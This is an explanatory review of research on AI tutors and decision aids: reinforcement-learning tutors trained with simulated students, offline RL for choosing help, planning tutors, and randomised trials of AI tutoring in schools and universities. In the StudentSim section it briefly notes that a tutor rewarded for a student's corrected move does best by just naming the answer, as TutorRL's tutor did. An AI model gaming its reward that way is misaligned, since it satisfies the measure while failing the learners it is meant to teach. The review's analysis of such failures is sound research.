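The scoring model rated the largest EDUARDO tutor's next message above the human teacher's 82% of the time before training and 89% after. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 75%. On a second set of dialogues, from the learning platform Eedi, the tutor's rate fell from 84% to 82% after training. On MathTutorBench, a benchmark of tutoring skills, the tutor scored 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80.

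Another benchmark, TutorMoments, uses a simulated student to recreate situations from real lessons. With a plain prompt, EDUARDO scored best of the five models tested on supporting the student's thinking (0.96) and on avoiding too much help (0.76). It came second on rigour, with 0.44 to Claude Opus 4.8's 0.48. When the prompt spelled out the marking criteria, Opus and two Gemini models scored 0.79–0.92 on rigour and EDUARDO scored 0.67. Its training had made it tutor well by default, but larger models could match or beat it when told what to do. With the plain prompt, the other models used 2.4 to 6.2 times as much private reasoning as EDUARDO, which makes them slower and more expensive to run.

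Scoring higher than human teachers on these benchmarks is limited evidence of better tutoring. In about 29% of their moves, the human tutors in TutorMoments gave answers or solved the problem together with the student, which these benchmarks mark down. Models also assigned all of these scores, based on the tutor's messages rather than what anyone learned from them.

### How realistic simulated students are

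EDUARDO's simulated student makes mistakes because it fails to solve the problem, not because it is pretending to be confused. It is a language model, though, so its mistakes may differ from a child's. Its instructions also state that it will be tested and should cooperate with the teacher.

Many other researchers ask a model to play a student. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such models resemble real students, using nearly 2,000 online chats in which human tutors helped middle school students with mathematics. For 382 of these chats, they gave a model the conversation up to each student turn, had it write the student's next message, and compared it with the real one.

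GPT-4.1 imitated students poorly when given simple instructions to act like one. It made the same kind of move as the real student, such as offering an answer or asking for information, only 50% of the time. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one 2% of the time. It also answered correctly too often. A version given a similar chat as an example wrote about 11 words per message, compared with 4 for real students.

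A much smaller model trained on the real chats chose the right kind of move 68% of the time, but it reproduced the student's mistake in only 5% of cases. GPT-4.1, given a summary of how the student behaved in the whole chat, reproduced the mistake in 19%. No model could score 100%, because students are partly unpredictable, and the best achievable score is unknown. Still, the low scores are worrying, because a tutor that practises on the wrong mistakes may learn to correct errors that its pupils don't make.

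*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, calls plausible wording the weakest evidence that a simulated student is realistic. A simulated student used to train a tutor must also react to different kinds of help as a real student would. A simulator that accurately predicts which problems students find hard might still react unrealistically to a guiding question.

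### Simulating particular people

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. Most people leave too few records to train a model from scratch, so the researchers first trained a small language model on many people's records, then trained it further on one person's own. For chess, they used 100,000 records from 100 players, then 1,000 from the player being simulated.

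Each simulator received two scores. Fidelity measures how well it reproduces what the person did without help; in chess, this is how often it predicts the player's move. Responsiveness measures how often the simulator gives the correct answer when it starts from one of the person's mistakes and receives a tutor's comment. The table compares StudentSim with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which imitated each person using a written profile.

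| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The chess comparison isn't quite fair, because StudentSim's profile of each player included a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves, and GPT-5.4 didn't get that list. Maia2 alone has a fidelity of 0.45, so StudentSim's training added about 0.06. Maia2 can't read a tutor's comments, and its responsiveness is 0.27.

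The responsiveness score for mathematics should also be treated with caution, because the same simulator scored 0.565 on one run and 0.952 on the next on a sample of 315 questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to tiny rounding differences that alter close decisions, and report that the full set of 879 questions gives stable results. But if rounding affected each question independently, it would be unlikely to change the average of 315 questions by so much.

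### Responsive compared with whom?

Responsiveness is measured against a chess engine's best move, the answer key in mathematics, or the teacher's correction in English, not against what real students did after receiving help. The chess and mathematics records contained no tutoring, so language models wrote the comments afterwards, and the people in those records never saw them.

A high score therefore means that the simulator is easy to teach, which may make it less realistic. If real players found the right move 60% of the time after a given kind of comment, a perfect simulation of them would score 0.60, far below StudentSim's 0.91.

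Yang and colleagues defend their choice by citing a tradition in educational testing that assesses what learners can achieve with help. They also note that collecting real revisions for every kind of comment would be expensive, and that training a tutor requires measuring whether its advice moved the student towards the right answer.

A simulated student that learns too easily can hide which advice works better. If a clear hint helps 60% of real students and a vague one helps 30%, but the simulated student succeeds 95% of the time with the clear hint and 90% with the vague one, training gives the tutor little incentive to choose the clear hint.

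In the chess results, StudentSim corrected its move more than 99% of the time when the comment diagnosed the mistake and explained the correction, but only 76% of the time when it consisted of guiding questions. A tutor rewarded for the corrected move would therefore do best by naming that move, just as TutorRL's tutor did best by stating the answer.

### A chess tutor rated by experts

Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor with StudentSim. The tutor comments on a real player's bad move, the simulator chooses a new move, and a chess engine scores the improvement. One of the experts' later ratings would assume a student who likes questions. To match that student, Yang and colleagues multiply the engine's score by

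e^(−2(1 − p))

where p is the estimated probability that the comment teaches by asking questions. A comment with p = 0.9 keeps 82% of its score, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 17%. A similar factor lowers the score of comments that misdescribe the board, for example by putting a piece on the wrong square.

Eight competitive chess players rated the results without knowing which tutor had written which comment. They made 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions.

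| Tutor | Comments with no seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit for a student who likes questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on every measure, but the simulated student may not be the reason. Only that tutor's reward included factors for asking questions and for describing the board correctly, which are close to two of the three qualities the players rated. On the quality of guidance, where the overlap is smaller, its lead over the GPT-5.4 version was 0.23 points. Isolating the simulator's effect would have required adding the same two factors to the GPT-5.4 reward.

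The reward also used the shared simulator from the first stage of training, not the simulators of individual students, so the experiment doesn't show whether imitating particular people helps to train a tutor.

### A reward with eight parts

Another way to make simulated students more realistic is to specify what they know. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the validity of simulated students depends on stating explicitly what the learner knows and how the learner learns. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulator that splits a problem into pieces of knowledge, records which ones the student has mastered, and updates the record during the lesson. It also gives each student five traits, such as attention and perseverance. Experts judging whether a reply came from a real student or this simulator were right 62% of the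 time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. For two earlier simulators, the figures were 63% and 65%.

PEARL doesn't give the student a test at the end. A judge model reads the whole dialogue and marks the tutor on eight qualities:

- accuracy
- not giving away answers
- completing the lesson
- keeping the amount of new material manageable
- guiding with questions
- getting the student to reflect on their own thinking
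- adapting to the student
- emotional support

If the lesson is incomplete, the tutor gets the lowest mark on all eight.

Adding up the marks would let whichever quality varies most dominate the training. Chang and colleagues therefore calculate the credit for each quality separately, dividing by the standard deviation as in standard GRPO, and then average the eight results. This gives every quality equal weight, which can have odd effects. Suppose one of two dialogues gets 0.9 for not giving away answers and 0.7 for emotional support, while the other gets 0.1 and 0.9. On these two qualities, the plain averages are 0.8 and 0.5. Under Chang and colleagues' method the dialogues tie, because the 0.2 difference in emotional support counts as much as the 0.8 difference in not giving away answers.

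Rewarding teaching quality through reinforcement learning raised the average mark from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but it also lengthened the dialogues from about 7 rounds to 17. With further adjustments and a penalty for extra turns, the final tutor scored 92.9 and needed only 7 rounds.

Those marks came from the model that had supplied the reward. A separate judge scored the tutor 69.1 before training and 84.2 after, and gave Gemini-3-Flash 90.4. Experienced teachers also compared complete dialogues without knowing which tutor was which. Counting ties as half, they preferred PEARL to the untrained version 66% of the time, but to GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash only 43% and 41% of the time.

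PEARL can reward things that EDUARDO's test doesn't measure, such as encouragement. But its tutor is trained to teach in ways the judge scores highly, and the judge agreed with teachers' preferences on 82% of 300 pairs of dialogues and on only 69% of the close ones. In EDUARDO, a teaching technique earns more reward only if it improves the student's test results, but the student is simulated and takes the test immediately after the lesson.

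### Human students

None of these four research teams tested whether human students learned from their tutor. TutorRL and EDUARDO taught only simulated students. Chess players rated the advice of the tutor trained with StudentSim, but the researchers didn't measure whether it improved anyone's play. Teachers read PEARL's dialogues but didn't use the tutor with a class.

Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in people, and one measured transfer or what people remembered later. Some of the 77 weren't trying to show that anyone learned, and several randomised trials have tested tutors built in other ways. Reinforcement learning has helped human pupils in at least one trial, which Adak and colleagues describe. It chose the order of practice problems for high school pupils over five months, and they did better on a final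 exam taken without AI than pupils who practised in a fixed order.

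## Adaptive decision support and planning tutors tested on people

An algorithm can choose a student's practice problems without writing any of the lesson. It can similarly choose what kind of help each adult at work sees before making a decision. One research group trained such a system on records of people's decisions. Another built tutors that grade how people plan against a calculated best way to plan. Both groups then tested people without the system, so they measured its effect on users as well as the quality of its help.

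### Choosing the kind of help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had people choose exercises for fictional characters. One was Daniel, an obese cook of 31 who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for him, and an expert in human movement had decided which set was right. A simulated AI recommended one of the sets, and about a quarter of its recommendations were wrong. For each question, the system could choose among four kinds of help:

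- nothing
- a recommendation with a reason
- the reason alone, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- a button that revealed the recommendation and the reason

The choice depended on five facts: which of four topics the question tested, whether the AI's recommendation was correct, how well the person had done on that topic so far, how well she had done on three opening questions without help, and whether she was high or low in "need for cognition", a personality measure of how willing someone is to think hard when they don't have to. The topic has four possible values and each other fact has two, which makes 64 states.

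The researchers first gave 142 people help chosen largely at random, to find out which help works in which state. The algorithm then learned only from the resulting records. This method, called offline reinforcement learning, is safer than learning during use because the algorithm never tries out help on users while it learns. But it can't discover the value of help that the records don't contain.

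The reward combines two objectives:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they correctly answer a later test question on the same topic without help. With λ = 0 the system optimizes only for accuracy, and with λ = 1 only for learning.

The learning reward depends on a later test, but recorded data already include the result. The researchers assigned that result to each earlier occasion when the person had received help with that topic. They had kept the kind of help constant for each topic until the next test, so it was fairly clear which kind to credit.

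The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from giving help a in state s. It corrects the estimate after each record:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where s′ is the next state, α is the size of the correction and γ is the weight on later rewards. For accuracy the researchers set γ to 0, so Q is roughly the share of people in state s who answered correctly with help a. For learning they set it to 0.99. The finished policy gives whichever help has the highest Q.

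There was little data, particularly on learning. The 142 people gave 3,408 practice answers but only 852 test answers after practice. With 64 states and four kinds of help, that is about 13 practice answers and three test answers per combination. Each test question also had only two options, so someone who had learned nothing could guess right half the time.

### Accuracy improved, but learning mostly didn't

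In the first evaluation, 316 people used the accuracy policy, the learning policy or a standard design that always showed a recommendation with a reason. People did better with the accuracy policy than with the standard design, whether they were high or low in need for cognition. With the accuracy policy, people high in need for cognition got 75% of the practice questions right, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone.

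The learning policy did less well. Among people low in need for cognition, those who used it scored higher on the final unaided test than those who used the accuracy policy, but no higher than those who used the standard design. Among people high in need for cognition, the policy made no detectable difference.

A second evaluation, with 964 people, used a longer test and added three policies. One always gave the reason alone, one chose help at random, and one weighted accuracy and learning equally. The accuracy policy again produced more correct answers than the learning policy or any of the three policies that ignored the user's state. Scores on the unaided test didn't differ significantly among the six policies. Among people high in need for cognition, those with the learning policy scored 0.29 standard deviations below those with random help, a gap just short of statistical significance.

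Buçinca and colleagues suggest several reasons. The second evaluation had only 15 practice questions, down from 21, which gave people less chance to learn. The explanations stated facts about exercise, but the task also required people to weigh a character's goals against his preferences. It is also possible that none of the four kinds of help taught people much, in which case no way of choosing among them could have produced much learning.

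The accuracy result also needs a caveat, because the system had access to whether each AI recommendation was wrong and learned to withhold the wrong ones. A real assistant can only estimate this, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the design is unrealistic.

For people low in need for cognition, meaning those who don't like to think hard, the learned accuracy policy treated the button much like no help. This led the researchers to discover that these people had pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Offering help on request may therefore do little for them.

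### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

If the available help was the problem, better explanations might solve it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ordinary people's choices to predict the mistake a person was most likely to make. The assistant then explained why its recommendation was better than that mistake. For example, it might explain why running is better than pilates for losing weight, instead of listing everything in favour of running. GPT-4 turned the comparison into prose.

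The experiment had 628 participants, who now chose from seven exercises.

| Help during practice | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Recommendation with a comparison to the likely mistake | 56% | 47% |

The difference between 58% and 56% could easily be due to chance, so people learned more with no detectable loss of accuracy. But the final test came straight after practice and had only five questions, so the eight-point gain over ordinary explanations is less than half a question per person. When the AI was wrong, people with either kind of explanation followed it 58% of the time. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

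### A quick answer now or more skill later

Teaching sometimes makes the current decision worse. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who predicts infections from tests that an algorithm chooses. The correct weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Her average squared error is the sum of the squared correct weight of each test she doesn't see and the squared error in her weight for each test she does see.

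Her error is 0.5² + 0.05² = 0.2525 if the algorithm shows her all three tests, and 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925 if it leaves out the most informative one, which she badly misjudges. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore leave that test out.

Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, her error is zero from the second patient on. With only two, it is 0.09 from then on, because she never learns to use the best test. Hiding the best test still gives a lower total error over two patients (0.1825 versus 0.2525), but showing it gives a lower total over three (0.2525 versus 0.2725).

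Whether the algorithm should teach the doctor depends on how much later patients count, which Noti and colleagues call the algorithm's patience. In this example, with an endless series of patients, teaching is better only if each patient counts for more than 64% as much as the one before. Whoever deploys the system sets the patience. If they set it too low for teaching, doctors never master the best test, but teaching gives the first patient a worse diagnosis for the benefit of later ones. In an emergency, Noti and colleagues think it may be best to work with what the doctor already knows.

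Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set the objective themselves rather than have managers impose it. They also want users to control data such as their need-for-cognition scores, which employers could use to discriminate against them.

This seems right as a default, but a user in a hurry will nearly always prefer the quick answer, and over a year those choices could add up to a loss of skill she never chose. She may also misjudge how much she is learning. In the second evaluation, people high in need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy policy than from the learning policy, although the test showed no such difference. A trainee doctor could instead decide in advance to get explanations on ordinary days and plain recommendations when someone is waiting. Even then, her wish to learn doesn't determine what her patients should put up with.

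### Rewarding good planning straight away

People also learn from rewards, and their rewards for good thinking also come late and depend partly on luck. *Learning to make better decisions*, an undated essay about the planning tutors, adds that the effort of thinking feels unpleasant right away, and argues that people therefore learn to think less than they should.

Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Enhancing metacognitive reinforcement learning using reward structures and feedback*, tested part of this on 304 people who planned airline routes for money. In one version, only people who planned to the end of the route made a profit. In the other, the researchers raised or lowered all the payoffs in each problem by a random amount. This didn't change which route was best, but a good plan could now lose money and a bad one could make money. People improved significantly over ten problems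 in the first version but not in the second.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the misleading payoffs but made people wait after a short-sighted plan. The wait was 7 × (2^(l − h) − 1) seconds, where l is the number of steps in the problem and h is how many steps ahead the person seemed to have planned. Someone who planned one step ahead in a three-step problem therefore waited 21 seconds. This feedback helped people learn to plan further ahead.

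In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) developed this into a tutor that grades each step of planning. The player moves a spider through a web in three steps and gains or loses the amount of money at each location. The amounts are hidden at first, and clicking to reveal one costs $1. They are ±$2 or ±$4 at first-step locations, ±$4 or ±$8 at second-step locations, and ±$24 or ±$48 at third-step locations, with the four amounts at each step equally likely. The clicks make planning observable, and the fee represents the effort of thinking.

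The researchers treat planning as a game of its own, in which each move is a click or a decision to stop. Q(b, c) is the money a player can expect, after all fees, if she knows b, makes click c and plans perfectly from then on. A computer finds it by starting from the situations where nothing is left to reveal and working backwards. The tutor then calculates

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

which is how much worse the click was than the best one available. A player who makes a mistake has to wait 2 + a · loss seconds while the tutor highlights a better click. The money still arrives only after the spider moves, but the player finds out about each planning mistake at once. This is the human counterpart of rewarding a model's reasoning steps, except that an exact calculation replaces the judge.

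### A three-step example

In a smaller web with two separate routes of three locations each, a player who moves without looking earns $0 on average. If she can look at only one location, she should pick the end of a route. Half the time she will find $24 or $48 and take that route. Otherwise she will take the other route, which is worth $0 on average. She can expect to earn (24 + 48 + 0 + 0)/4 = $18, minus the $1 fee for looking. Looking at a first-step location would earn her an average of only (2 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = $1.50, minus the same fee.

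With no limit on clicks, the best strategy still starts at the end of a route and earns about $19.80 on average. Looking at a first-step location first lowers her average earnings by only about $1, because she can still check the ends afterwards, while moving without looking at all loses the whole $19.80.

Callaway and colleagues chose *a* so that a player who moves without planning waits 42 seconds. In this example, that makes *a* about 2, and looking at the first step leads to a wait of about 4 seconds. If the player moves straight after that look, she waits nearly 40 seconds more because she has ignored the locations that matter most.

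In the full game, the best strategy also starts at the ends. As soon as the player finds $48, she should go there without checking what lies on the way.

### Present bias, transfer and retention

Present bias is the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. In this game, a player shows it by looking only at first-step locations. *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, by Lieder, Callaway and colleagues, reports early experiments with about 50 people per group. The share of people who planned this way fell from 45.1% to 0% with the tutor and from 37.7% to 9.4% with practice alone. The share who used a near-optimal strategy rose from zero to 50.9% with the tutor and to 26.4% without it.

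Callaway and colleagues ran larger experiments with an extra comparison group, whose members received feedback only on where they moved the spider. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing routes at random and 100 is the score for the best known strategy. Nobody received feedback during these tests.

| Test after training | People recruited | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
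|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equal payoffs at every step, after training on it | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip with hotel prices | 1,380 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Feedback on people's moves was no better than no feedback in the first four tests, so telling people what they should have done didn't teach them how to work it out. Feedback on how they planned had an effect that lasted overnight and carried over to a harder game. In the first test, people who had received feedback on their planning started from the end of a route on 97.7% of problems, compared with 66.1% for people who had received no feedback.

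The benefit shrank in the road trip task, which is a better guide to everyday life. People had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport, and hotel prices varied most in those cities, so it again helped to start from the end. The group that had received feedback on planning checked an airport hotel first on only 46.3% of trips, although nearly all of them had learned to plan backwards in training. Their lead over the group with feedback on moves could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also just asked everyone how the lesson might apply to planning a road trip, a hint people rarely get in everyday life.

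In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in a game where it had no particular advantage. They had learned the strategy but not when to use it. Callaway and colleagues think this problem needs solving before anyone deploys such tutors.

It is unclear whether the tutor's feedback is what helps people. Lieder and colleagues compared three ways to teach the strategy and tested people a day later on the five-step game. People who only read about the strategy earned $24.20 per problem, those who read about it and practised with the tutor earned $38.00, and those who read about it and watched a video of it earned $38.80. A video is much cheaper to make than a tutor, although someone still has to discover the strategy first.

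Callaway and colleagues also tested the waiting penalties and the advice about better clicks separately. People who got both scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for people who got no feedback. Those who got only penalties scored 77.7 and those who got only advice scored 71.8, neither significantly different from the no-feedback group.

### Learning from records or solving the problem

The planning tutor taught people more reliably than the exercise assistant, perhaps partly because it had a better learning signal. The assistant had to infer the value of its help from a few hundred answers to two-option test questions, whereas the tutor could calculate the value of every click because its designers had set the payoffs, the probabilities and the fee for clicking.

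That precision is hard to get outside a game. The LASIK patient's thoughts don't appear as clicks, and nobody can put a number on the burden of thinking about halos for another ten minutes. A system that learns from records doesn't need those numbers, but it does need many people who face similar decisions and a test of whether they have become better at making them. Neither approach suits a decision that someone makes once, but an eye clinic could collect such records to train the staff who advise patients.

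### Towards everyday decisions

Exact solutions quickly become impossible as problems grow. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) extended the method to larger planning problems, and *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extended it to problems where people can't observe everything they need to know.

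Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, then studied a task closer to office work. A manager has to choose a project and can pay experts to rate each one on several criteria. The experts differ in reliability and in the fees they charge. Three projects, three criteria, two experts and ratings from 1 to 5 already give 6¹⁸, or about 100 trillion, possible states of knowledge.

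Their method therefore uses a shortcut. It picks the question that would most improve the decision, after subtracting the cost of asking, if the manager had to decide right afterwards. The shortcut can miss questions that are useful only in combination, but it is fast enough for a tutor to use. The tutor taught the resulting strategy to about 100 people, who made better use of the experts than two control groups did. The problem came from a real financial institution, but the researchers scored the decisions in a simulation rather than by the results of real projects.

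### Feedback on how people use a language model

A language-model assistant can record what a learner asks it to do, although it can't calculate the value of each thought. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) used such records in an experiment on fractions with 704 people, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling*. The assistant gave general guidance by default and full answers on request. Some participants saw messages between exercises about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. Some earned points for independence: 10 for a correct answer with no more than general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

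The messages cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by 51%. Someone who would otherwise have got 60% of the test right would get about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome, much like the planning tutor's waiting penalties when used alone. Maier and colleagues left the full answers available throughout, so users could still get a quick answer.

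*MetaCLASS* (Liu and Baraniuk, 2026) tested whether language models could pick the right one of 11 coaching moves in a conversation, such as prompting a learner to plan or to check her work. The best model was right 43.2% of the time. Saying nothing was the right move in 41.7% of turns, so a coach that never spoke would have scored almost as well as the best model. The models chose silence in only 6.6% of the turns where it was right.

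## Randomised trials of assistants and tutors

Buçinca, Callaway and their colleagues tested people within about a day, on tasks the researchers had designed. Trials in schools, universities and workplaces can last longer and use tools that people could actually get, but researchers have much less control over what users do. Researchers assign the aid at random, so a later difference between the groups comes either from being given it or from chance differences in who was assigned to each group.

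### What to measure

When a pupil practises fractions with an AI tutor, researchers can measure how many problems she gets right with the tutor, how many she gets right afterwards without it, how she does on problems unlike the ones she practised (transfer), and how much she can still do weeks later (retention).

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes Y for the work a person produces with the tool and K for what she can do without it, including later and on new problems. Learning is the change in K over a period of use:

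ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y can rise while ΔK is zero or negative. ΔK is also sometimes positive when Y stays flat or falls, because practice that feels hard often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly.

Fan also separates the help that a trial assigns from the thinking that the person does. A pupil can click through hints without reading them, and a pupil who gets full answers can check each one. Random assignment therefore shows the effect of being given a certain kind of tutor, but not the effect of using it well, because users choose how they use it.

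Most of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil from the middle of her year group to about the 60th percentile.

### Better with the aid, worse without it

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor, and others with the same model set up to give hints instead of solutions. According to Fan, the plain tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but those pupils then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than pupils who had never had a tutor. The hinting version raised practice scores by 127% but made no detectable difference to exam scores, so the hints seem to have prevented most of the harm.

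Working adults can also learn less when they use an assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Participants completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which was not a significant difference.

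The gap is 0.74 SD, but with 52 people the true effect could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3. Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as the group without AI, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may simply have been better programmers.

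The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the final round, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The help-seekers' scores while using the AI overstated how well they would do without it.

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision. According to Fan, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among students who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their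 gains once they no longer had it. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a gain of 0.23 SD among 334 university students preparing for an exam.

One of the largest effects came from a preregistered experiment with 968 people, which Fan reviews. It reversed the usual roles by having participants practise empathic communication while the AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 SD on most measures. But making people do more of the work isn't always better. In another of the trials, which lasted a semester, students who got only prompts to reflect on their work often did nothing with them, while those who got direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work.

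Trials measure transfer and retention less often. In an essay-writing trial with 117 people, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to knowledge or transfer. A trial with 120 people gave a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports on 55 students who were asked to recall a line of code from programs they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. After 48 hours, the figures were 65% and 45%. The gap in accurate recall had narrowed, but the share who couldn't recall any line stayed at 4% among students who had worked without AI and rose from 24% to 41% among those who had used it.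 On one task, the students without AI had also worked for nearly twice as long (11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9), and the extra time alone could account for some of the difference.

### Sierra Leone: a tutor inside the lesson

Google's trial in Sierra Leone made it unusually likely that pupils would use an AI tutor. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the trial randomly assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in Google's Gemini app, while the others continued with ordinary lessons. All of the teachers had attended the same day of training, and many taught both kinds of class.

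Teachers in the Gemini classes used the tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. They introduced the topic and wrote the prompts that started each conversation. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes, before the class discussed the results. Pupils averaged about 15 hours with the tutor, 25% more than Google had asked for.

An outside company wrote and marked the tests, half of which covered topics taught during the trial. Scores rose by 0.258 SD more in the Gemini classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large. Google also reports an effect of 0.38 SD for pupils who used the tutor for at least 12 hours. This is roughly the overall effect divided by the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours, which assumes that pupils who used it for less time gained nothing. Google's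 separate estimate of 0.016 SD per hour would imply a gain of only 0.19 SD from 12 hours.

Pupils with higher starting scores gained more, by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation in starting score. Taken literally, that means a benefit of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one below. Google suspects that motivation, reading ability and familiarity with computers limited the weaker pupils' gains.

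### Tennessee: a tutor one click away

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, with pupils who were behind in mathematics and already attended remedial sessions. The trial randomised 53 grades within the schools and kept the assignment for two school years. In the treated grades, pupils practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available in a chat window. The tutor gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers.

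Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which included practice software in all but four of the 18 schools. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus an AI tutor with a mixture of small-group teaching, worksheets and other practice programs.

Maths scores rose by an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The combined estimate for the two years, 0.062 SD, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Oreopoulos and Low also give 0.14 SD for a full year of participation in the second year. Khan, who founded the platform, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that this is the number he wants "to anchor on". The 0.14 figure comes from dividing the second-year effect of 0.084 by 0.61, the share of pupils still in the sessions, so it is too high if pupils who had left kept any benefit from their earlier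 practice.

Records from the second year show that the AI contributed little to these sessions. Although 96% of pupils tried the tutor, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages pupils sent, 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, but this did not detectably change how often pupils used it.

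Students in the trial gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor range from 0.005 to 0.009 SD per hour, so practice alone could explain the whole gain.

### Maryland: lower grades with a tool few students used

Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The university had built a GPT-4o assistant that drew on each course's materials. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added it to their courses.

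Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the tool than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, which wasn't significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

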